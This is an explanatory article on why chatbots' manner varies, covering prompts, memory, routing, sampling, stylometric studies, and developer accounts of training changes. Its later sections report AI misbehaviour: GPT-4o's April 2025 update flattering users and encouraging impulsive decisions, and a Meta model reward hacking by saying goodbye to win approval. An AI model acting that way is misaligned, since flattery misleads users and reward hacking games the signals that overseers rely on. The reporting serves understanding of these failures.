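# Why the same chatbot can feel different, and what that feeling says about its ability

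## What stands between a user's message and a chatbot's reply

An AI chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models. These are mathematical systems trained on enormous amounts of text, and they produce a reply one small piece at a time.

People who use several chatbots tend to find that they differ in tone and in which questions they will answer. A single chatbot can also seem warm on Monday and curt on Thursday, or sharp in one conversation and dim in the next. Sometimes this happens because the company has changed the model. But the model is only one part of the product, and the other parts can alter a reply while the model stays the same.

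When a user sends a message, the product usually starts by assembling a text for the model to read. Software may check that text for risky content or choose which of several models will answer. The chosen model then calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and a random draw selects one. These two steps repeat until the reply is complete. Companies arrange the details differently and publish only some of them.

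### The text the model reads

What the user types is often a small share of what the model receives. The context is all the text the model reads before it replies: hidden instructions, notes from earlier conversations, files, search results and the conversation so far. It has a maximum size. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users, gives a figure of up to a million tokens for the company's leading models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. (A token is the chunk of text that a model works in, either a whole word or part of one.)

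The system prompt comes first. It contains instructions that the product's operator places before the conversation, and the user usually does not see it. In Claude's apps, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it supplies current facts, such as which models the company offers, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises it from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to developers who connect their own software to Claude. The same model can therefore behave differently in the app and in a developer's program.

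Many products also add memory, in the form of notes or extracts from the user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved details, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, and what ChatGPT remembers can change over time. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a newer memory system, compares two answers to a user who asks what to buy for automatic flash metering in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general shopping list and left the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it named the user's camera, housing and flashes and recommended a specific trigger. OpenAI picked the example to promote the feature, so it doesn't show how often memory helps this much. Still, somebody who saw both answers and didn't know about memory might well think the second came from a better model.

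The model keeps nothing between messages. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while people use it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the basic interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's software sends the full conversation history with every request and the model processes all of it again. Earlier replies in that history need not come from Claude. A developer can write them and label them as the assistant's, and the model will continue from there. Servers can avoid some of the resending and reprocessing. Anthropic is testing an option in which its servers hold the conversation for a few minutes, and servers commonly store intermediate calculations for text that the model has already processed. Neither shortcut gives the model a memory of its own, and the next reply still depends on the earlier text.

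Continuity, including continuity of tone, comes from the context. If a user and a chatbot have been joking for an hour, the jokes are in the text that the model reads, which makes more jokes likely. A new chat starts without them, unless memory brings some back. Details can also be lost within a chat. When a long chat nears the size limit, Claude's app has the model replace the history with a summary, which Anthropic notes may leave some details out. A chatbot that stops following a request from two hours ago may no longer have that request in its context.

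### Which model answers

A router is software that decides which model answers a given message. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one that the company introduced in August 2025. GPT-5 consisted of a fast model for most questions and a slower one for harder problems. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". After a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models took over. Two messages sent to GPT-5 a minute apart could therefore go to different models.

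OpenAI has since given users more of this choice. By late 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users could pick a thinking level from a range that depended on their plan. In most business and university workspaces, the fastest level no longer switches to a slower one on its own, according to *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. ChatGPT may still automatically switch a user who reaches a limit to another model, and older models may still reroute certain requests for safety.

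Those thinking levels are a form of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI gives developers a scale that can run from "none" to "max", depending on the model. Lower settings favour speed, while higher ones favour more thorough answers. Higher effort also makes Claude more likely to search and check before it replies. The same weights can therefore produce a more rushed and less detailed reply at low effort than at high effort.

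Safety systems can also change which model replies. A safety classifier is a smaller automated system that checks requests or replies for risky content. In a fallback, the system hands a flagged request to another, usually less capable, model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier detects a restricted biology task, the system passes the request from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in that field. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger one. The app displays a notice and labels the reply with the model that wrote it. It then stays with the substitute for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so anyone who misses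 the notice will keep judging Fable by another model's answers.

### How the model produces a reply

The model that answers gets its weights from two stages of training. In the first, it learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, which lets it continue almost any document. The second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. OpenAI first trains the model on good answers written by people or by existing models. The model then writes its own answers, which are given scores called reward signals, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores can reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and also whether users like it.

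The balance among these signals shapes a model's character as well as its accuracy. Too much weight on users' approval can encourage sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Post-training also gives the model a default persona, the assistant character it plays unless instructed otherwise. A system prompt can replace this persona. The model can also move away from it gradually during a conversation, which researchers call persona drift.

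When the model receives the context, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) says vocabularies usually contain 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These steps need not involve chance. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that the same weights and context, under the same numerical conditions, give the same probabilities. Chance enters when the software picks a token. The probabilities can be pictured as laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1, with each token taking up a stretch as long as its probability. The software generates a random-looking number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. It adds the token to the context, and the model calculates again.

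Suppose a user writes that a cake has collapsed, and suppose the reply can open in only three ways: with "Sorry" (probability 0.5), "The" (0.3) or "Cakes" (0.2). The chance that two runs open with the same word is the chance that both draw "Sorry", plus the chance that both draw "The", plus the chance that both draw "Cakes":

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

The two runs start the same way 38% of the time and differently the other 62%, although nothing in the product has changed. A different opening also affects the rest of the reply, because each new token depends on the ones before it. "Sorry" makes a sympathetic reply more likely, while "The" may lead straight into a diagnosis. A user could find the chatbot kind after reading the first reply and brisk after reading the second.

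Developers can adjust how adventurous the draw is through a setting called temperature, written T. The rule is to raise each probability to the power 1/T and then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + p₃^(1/T))

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. The highest probability rises and the other two fall. A temperature above 1 does the reverse.

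| Temperature | "Sorry" | "The" | "Cakes" | Two runs open alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 35% |

As the temperature T approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, though in practice the servers' arithmetic can still make two runs differ. Always picking the most likely token can make text repetitive, while a very high temperature makes poor continuations more likely. Developers cannot set the temperature for some models. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic removed with Claude Opus 4.7.

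None of this changes the model's weights. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) explains that temperature leaves what the model knows unchanged and affects only how widely sampling ranges over the model's probabilities.

A real reply involves hundreds of draws. Many are nearly certain, such as the word after "the United States of", but small chances of a difference add up. If two runs had a 99% chance of agreeing at each token, they would agree throughout a 200-token reply only about 13% of the time. An unchanged chatbot will therefore usually word its answer differently when asked the same question twice.

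Chance is only one possible reason a chatbot's answers vary. Hydari and Iqbal separate the random draw from other sources of variation, such as a rewritten context, a different model version or a web page that has changed since the last search. Fixing the random numbers would remove none of these other sources. Someone who asks a question twice and gets a good answer and a bad one cannot tell from those two answers what caused the difference. Repeating the question many times with the same settings would at least show how much the answers vary by chance.

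### Felt personality, behaviour and capability

Saying that a chatbot has "changed" conflates three things that can change independently. Felt personality is the character a user attributes to a chatbot from its tone, warmth, reply length, caution and habits of speech. Behaviour is what a model does in a given setting. Capability is what a model can do when prompted and configured well, as measured by tasks with checkable results.

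Suppose the chatbot answers the question about the collapsed cake on Monday with five possible causes and a friendly explanation of each. Overnight, the operator adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to be brief. On Tuesday, the chatbot answers the same question in two sentences, saying that the oven was probably too cool and that a thermometer would show whether it was. The behaviour has changed, from five causes to one. The felt personality has probably changed too, and one user may find the new reply cold while another finds it refreshingly direct. The capability has not changed. If the user asks for every likely cause, explained in full, the same weights can produce Monday's list again. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes a verbosity setting, with low, medium and high values, that developers can also use to shorten replies.

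A user who decides on Tuesday that the chatbot has become less knowledgeable is wrong about the model but may still have a fair complaint. If the real fault was too much baking powder, the short reply left out the one thing the user needed, even though the model could have mentioned it. In other cases, a less capable model is writing the answers after a fallback, so the user is right that the chatbot has become weaker, even if they blame the wrong model.

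Nobody observes a model's capability directly. Formal tests and everyday impressions both rely on its behaviour. In a formal test, the testers choose conditions to bring out what the model can do, and a poor prompt or a low effort setting will make it look weaker than it is. Vibe-testing, which means judging a model informally with one's own prompts and criteria, usually involves fewer trials and looser control over the settings. Developers do it too. Before each launch, OpenAI has experienced staff spend time with the new model, alongside the formal evaluations, and calls these sessions "vibe checks".

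The evidence on how chatbots' behaviour, people's perceptions and chatbots' capability relate comes from several sources. Measurements of chatbots' text, developers' incident reports and laboratory experiments mostly cover behaviour and its causes. Surveys of users and experiments in which people rate answers mostly cover perception, and tests of ability mostly cover capability.

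## How chatbots differ in manner when their text is measured

A user who finds one chatbot chatty and another dry could be imagining the difference. Researchers can check by studying the text alone. If every model wrote the same way, nobody could tell from a reply which model had produced it, however many replies they studied.

### Naming the model behind a text

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, could identify which model wrote a reply. The researchers gave the same prompts to five models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 replies from each. They trained the classifier on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the correct model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

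To check whether the classifier was only picking up length and layout, the researchers ran a similar test on four smaller models, where it had scored 96.3%. It still scored 93.0% when they told those models to answer in a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they banned lists, bold type and other formatting. They also altered the five chatbots' replies in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

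| What the classifier received | Correct (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|
| The original replies | 97.1% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A rewording by another model | 91.4% |
| The words alone, in random order | 88.9% |
| The layout alone, without the words | 73.1% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| The letters alone, in random order | 39.1% |

The result for scrambled words shows that much of the difference between the models is in vocabulary. GPT-4o more often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude more often used "according to" and "based on". The classifier still did well on Chinese translations, which contain none of those phrases, so the models must also have differed in what they said and how much detail they gave. A summary omits much of that detail, which would explain why accuracy fell sharply.

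These differences between models are also much larger than the variation from random draws. Sun and colleagues generated replies from one small Llama model at five temperatures between 0 and 1 and trained a classifier to identify the temperature. It was right only 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

A user might not notice the differences that the classifier detected. It was trained on 10,000 labelled examples from each model, and it could use cues that few readers would notice, such as Claude's relatively rare use of "the" and "and". A tiny difference is enough for high accuracy if it is consistent.

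By late 2026, general-purpose models could also identify which company's model had written a single text, without special training. For *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked five leading models who had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon did so for about 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol for 59%.

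The detectors did far worse on the other eight companies, where even Fable 5.2 was right only 35% of the time. It also identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The detectors may have lacked information about the new models, since they usually named an older model from the same company and did better on models that had been public for longer. The result therefore doesn't show that a company's successive versions all write alike.

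Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each mistook at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's, and noted the same dry wit in both. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, and the resemblance is consistent with that. An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows that such training can make models sound alike. A classifier could tell a Llama model from a Gemma model 96.5% of the time. After the researchers trained both on the same ChatGPT dialogues, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

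### Putting the differences into words

A classifier can establish that two models differ without telling anyone how. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, built a system that looks for differences a person could recognise. They define a "vibe" as a scale on which two texts can differ, such as formal to friendly. The system compares two models in three stages:

1. **Discovery.** GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts with both models' answers and proposes scales on which the answers differ. The system keeps the scales that come up most often.
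2. **Validation.** Two other models act as judges and place further pairs of answers on each scale. A pair scores 1 if model A's answer is higher on the scale, −1 if it is lower and 0 if there is no clear difference. Each judge sees every pair twice, in both orders, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as 0.
3. **Iteration.** The system returns to the pairs that its scales failed to tell apart and asks for new scales that might separate them.

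A useful scale should pass three tests. First, it should be consistent, meaning that the two judges agree more often than they would by chance. The researchers measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and they drop any scale below 0.2. Second, the scale should separate the models, which the researchers measure by averaging the scores. If model A is friendlier in 60 pairs out of 100, less friendly in 20 and equally friendly in 20, the average is (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.4. They drop scales below 0.05. Third, the scores should help predict which answer people preferred. The system reports this result but does not use it to discard scales.

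Dunlap and colleagues tried the system on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They compared Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in April 2024, with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was funnier, gave more examples and used more bold and italic type. It also used "I", "we" and "you" about three times as often and commented less on ethics. Using only such scales, a simple statistical model identified Llama's answer 80% of the time. It predicted which answer people preferred only 61% of the time, while guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

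The scales' accuracy also depended on the subject of the conversation. After one round of discovery, they identified the model in 74% of writing and chat conversations but only 65% of those about science, technology and mathematics. Someone who uses chatbots mainly for coding may therefore notice less difference between them than someone who uses them for stories.

Two models can also differ in manner when neither is more accurate. On mathematics problems that GPT-4o and Llama-405B had both solved correctly, the scales could be used to identify which model wrote an answer 97% of the time. Llama put its work under headings and explained even simple sums at length, while GPT-4o wrote less and used more notation.

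VibeCheck's developers acknowledge that its judges are often wrong and that a second run can produce different scales. When VibeCheck compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, it found most of the differences that 200 human annotators had found. One it missed was ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts.

For models from late 2026, Desai and colleagues compiled profiles from the reasons that their detectors gave:

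- **GPT** hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence and likes aphorisms. Its stories have clipped dialogue.
- **Claude** treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit and ends its stories quietly.
- **Gemini** piles up adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, and its news articles contain invented sources and quotations.

The detectors largely agreed with one another, but a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its answer. The profiles also may not apply to a chat about a tax form, because the texts were stories and journalism.

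Differences also show up in simple counts, which don't depend on a model's opinion. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared 2,500 texts each from Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini with human writing. Vocabulary variety best identified Gemini's texts, while GPT's stood out more in readability scores and the proportions of vowels and consonants.

### Refusals, values and frustration

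Part of what feels like a chatbot's personality is what it declines to do. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that each set one reasonable value against another. In one, a user about to address the company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and looked closely at the requests on which the models' responses differed most.

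On these requests, Claude models more often stressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models stressed efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stressed emotional depth. OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to refuse outright, while Claude models tended to give at least some explanation when they refused. One grieving user asked for a birthday letter in the voice of a dead father that used his nickname for his child. Unlike most of the other models, three Claude models offered sympathy but declined to write as the father.

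The researchers selected requests on which models disagreed, so differences in everyday use are probably smaller. Also, not every refusal comes from the model's own training. Claude Opus 4 refused far more requests about biology than about other topics, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a separate safety classifier. A user would probably have attributed those refusals to the model itself.

Models also react differently to failure. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports what several models wrote when given tasks such as number puzzles with no solution. In its most frustrated replies, Google's open model Gemma wrote about "struggling" and taking a deep breath. Gemini called its own mistakes "unacceptable" or "inexcusable", while Claude wrote nothing stronger than "ugh" and "argh". GPT-5.2 and the open model OLMo stayed almost entirely technical. These are extremes, and most users will rarely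 see them.

### How manner changes from one version to the next

VibeCheck can find different scales each time it runs, which makes it awkward for following a chatbot over time. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, use a fixed list of 40 traits instead, and they have since added models from 2026. They gave 500 real users' prompts to ten models and paired each answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt. For each trait, a judge model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) decided which answer showed more of it, or whether the trait separated them at all. The result is a number called strength:

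strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer over the other. Agreement is the share of those picks that went to the model under test. Strength works out to the model's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1, with GPT-4o at 0. A strength of −0.85 for length could mean that a model wrote the shorter answer in 92.5% of pairs and the longer one in 7.5%.

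| Model | Longer | More bold and italics | Ends with a question | Compliments the user's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 | −0.43 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.71 | −0.14 | 0.55 |
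| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.10 | 0.03 |

These numbers show how much a chatbot can change under one brand, although they don't measure quality. GPT-5-Chat wrote longer answers than GPT-4o, while GPT-5.1-Chat wrote much shorter ones and dropped most of the bold type. Gemini stopped routinely complimenting questions between versions 2.5 and 3.1.

For each of 40 traits, Findeis and colleagues found the largest gap between any two versions in each model family, then averaged these gaps. The average was 0.26 for the three newer ChatGPT models and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. These ChatGPT models therefore differed more from one another, which is consistent with users saying that ChatGPT's character kept changing, although the averages can't show whether any particular user would have noticed.

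The judge's reliability varies by trait. Two of the researchers checked 101 pairs from Chatbot Arena on ten traits. Where both they and the judge marked a trait as applicable, they chose the same answer 88% of the time on average. The researchers also repeated the model comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The figures in the table changed fairly little, but some others changed drastically. The Gemini judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro politer than GPT-4o (0.47), but the Claude judge rated it less polite (−0.22). Politeness ratings therefore depend partly on the judge, whereas length and bold type are easy to see.

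The same method can measure which traits voters favour, by treating the preferred answers as if they came from the model under test. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from mid-2024, voters tended to prefer answers that had more structured formatting (0.17), were longer (0.16) and were more factually correct (0.11). In PRISM, a collection of conversations about controversial topics, voters also tended to prefer polite and formal language. These correlations don't prove that people chose answers because of those traits.

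Even two versions with nearly the same name can behave very differently. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while an experimental version was competing on Chatbot Arena. Anyone who had chosen Maverick for its manner on the Arena would have downloaded a much drier model. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts. The Arena version scored 0.97 for length, 0.95 for enthusiasm and 0.92 for complimenting the user's question, meaning its answer showed more of each trait in almost every pair.

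In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest models. They also point out that a company can replace a model without changing its name. The Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026, and three days later it switched its developer service to a less repetitive version under the same name. Someone who found the model repetitive on 24 September and better on 26 September may well have been right.

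## Developers' accounts of training that changed a chatbot's character

Measurements of a chatbot's text can show that its manner changed between versions, but they rarely show why. The company that trained the model is better placed to find out, because it knows what it altered, can compare unreleased versions, and can search users' conversations for patterns. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two occasions when training accidentally changed ChatGPT's character. In April 2025 ChatGPT began flattering its users, and from late 2025 OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

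### How rewards shape character

The example answers used at the start of post-training already shape a model's character. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers select examples of how a model should and should not behave. Warm, chatty examples tend to produce a warm, chatty assistant.

In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model learns from reward scores instead. A score of 0.9 doesn't show whether the answer earned it by being correct, by being cheerful or by using a particular word. If cheerful answers score higher on average, training makes the model more cheerful, whether or not anyone intended that.

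Developers usually combine several reward signals and give each a weight. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. Answer A points out that the business plan leaves out the rent. Answer B calls the plan inspiring and mentions the rent in passing. A signal for quality gives A 0.8 and B 0.7. The company then adds a second signal, which predicts how much users will like each answer, and this gives A 0.4 and B 0.9. If w is the weight of the new signal, then:

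total score = quality + w × approval

| Weight of approval (w) | Answer A (frank) | Answer B (flattering) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Training pushes the model towards answers like A when the weight is below 0.2 and towards answers like B when it is above 0.2, even though the quality signal still scores A higher by the same margin. Real systems are more complicated, but adding a signal can reverse the direction of training in the same way.

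### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had released five major updates to it in the previous year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies.

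In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*. They report that OpenAI narrowed many candidates for the new model down to the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. It then ran A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions and the company compares the results. Users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day after using it. OpenAI's other evaluations of the model's behaviour also generally looked good.

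Some of OpenAI's expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. The update had good test results, and the company chose to launch it despite these impressions.

The update reached all users by Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who pitched a "soggy cereal cafe" as a joke. ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

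Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of this. A company can edit a prompt much faster than it can replace a model. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT every day that week could have talked to the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again.

#### Why the tests missed it

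OpenAI's A/B tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product. The new model had been trained partly on the same thumbs ratings. A model trained to win approval should do well in a test that measures approval, so the good result was weak evidence that the answers had improved. OpenAI's pre-launch checks also included no test for sycophancy, though its expert testers noticed that something was wrong. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

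OpenAI promised to let problems of behaviour and personality block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of default personalities.

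#### How far to trust OpenAI's account

The main facts are well supported. OpenAI had little reason to invent a story in which it overruled its own testers, and the employees who spoke to *The New York Times* described the same decision. The cause is less certain. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, it said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that the thumbs signal had "likely" amplified the shift and that memory sometimes made the flattery worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not describe retraining the model with one change removed at a time, which would have shown how much each contributed.

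The two accounts also differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

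OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced and left out its chief executive's criticism of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count that version, a late-March update called GG, among those that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company didn't want to go back further, despite GG's personality, because GG had brought improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A user who still found ChatGPT flattering in May could therefore have been right.

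#### A test that changed only one weight

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran the kind of experiment that the GPT-4o account lacks. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, though only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a model on a million past replies to predict which would receive a heart, and used its predictions as a reward in training three versions of a Llama model. The versions differed only in the weight on that reward, while the weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

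| Weight of the heart signal | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful and gained exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. The 16% drop in the helpfulness score doesn't show that the chatbot became less capable, because the score came from a model trained on annotators' preferences.

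The developers did not intend the goodbyes. People often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and past replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The model learned this pattern in training. When one user typed gibberish, the version trained with the most weight on hearts said goodbye turn after turn. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

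Because only one weight differed, the experiment shows that an approval signal alone can change a chatbot's manner. Han and colleagues did not measure flattery, so the experiment doesn't show that the signal must produce it. The effect may depend on when people click. The heart signal made Meta's model end conversations early and halved its follow-up questions, whereas GPT-4o's testers complained that HH was too eager to keep talking.

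### The goblins

One of the personalities OpenAI offered in ChatGPT caused the next problem, an increase in the words "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the release, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common. This didn't seem alarming at the time. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words had been before, so they may still have been rare.

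With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more frequent, and staff noticed that many came from users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt asked for a "playful and wise AI mentor" who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Compared with all other responses, that is about 78 times as many goblins per response:

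(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt alone might have explained this, since a model told to be playful may use odd metaphors. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with these words. Nobody had intended to reward mentions of goblins, which were probably just one way for an answer to sound playful.

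That still left a third of the goblin mentions unexplained, because the reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked the words during training, both with the prompt and without it. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, though from a much lower level.

OpenAI suspects a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers mention goblins.
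2. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
3. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for further training.
4. The model imitates the examples, goblins included.

A search of the example answers for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

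OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, the quickest remedy was a change to the prompt, as it had been with GPT-4o, so OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid mentioning goblins.

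The evidence for this explanation is good, though OpenAI didn't retrain a model without the Nerdy reward to confirm it. Mentions of goblins clustered where the explanation predicts, the reward favoured them, and they persisted in a later model whose training data contained them. There is less evidence from outside OpenAI. A LessWrong post, *goblin mode 24 hours later*, reports that LM Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, also found signs of the habit in its traffic. The post's own test, about an hour of simple one-message prompts to the GPT models, produced no goblins. The habit may appear mainly in longer or more playful conversations, so a quick test could easily miss it.

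Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* shows that people were already joking online about the anti-goblin instruction in Codex by 28 April 2026. OpenAI published its explanation the next day, more than a month after it had retired the Nerdy personality. Companies may never explain changes that outsiders don't notice, so the published cases probably overrepresent changes that were embarrassing, funny or easy to spot.

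### When a trained habit spreads

The goblins prompted a more controlled study with small open models. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined when a habit learned under one system prompt also appears under others. They generated answers to ordinary questions, making sure every answer included the word "goblin". They trained each copy of a model to imitate these answers under one of 15 system prompts, then tested it under other prompts as well.

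When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit of mentioning goblins spread widely to other prompts. The Qwen model mentioned them in 56% of its answers under the training prompt and 39% under other prompts, and the Llama model in 60% and 51%. More distinctive training prompts tended to keep the habit contained. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's default persona influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that training under a prompt that leaves the model close to this persona changes the persona itself, so the new behaviour appears under other prompts too. The further a prompt's internal effect was from the default, the more contained a habit tended to stay, with a correlation of 0.72 in the Qwen model and 0.59 in the Llama model (1 would be a perfect correlation).

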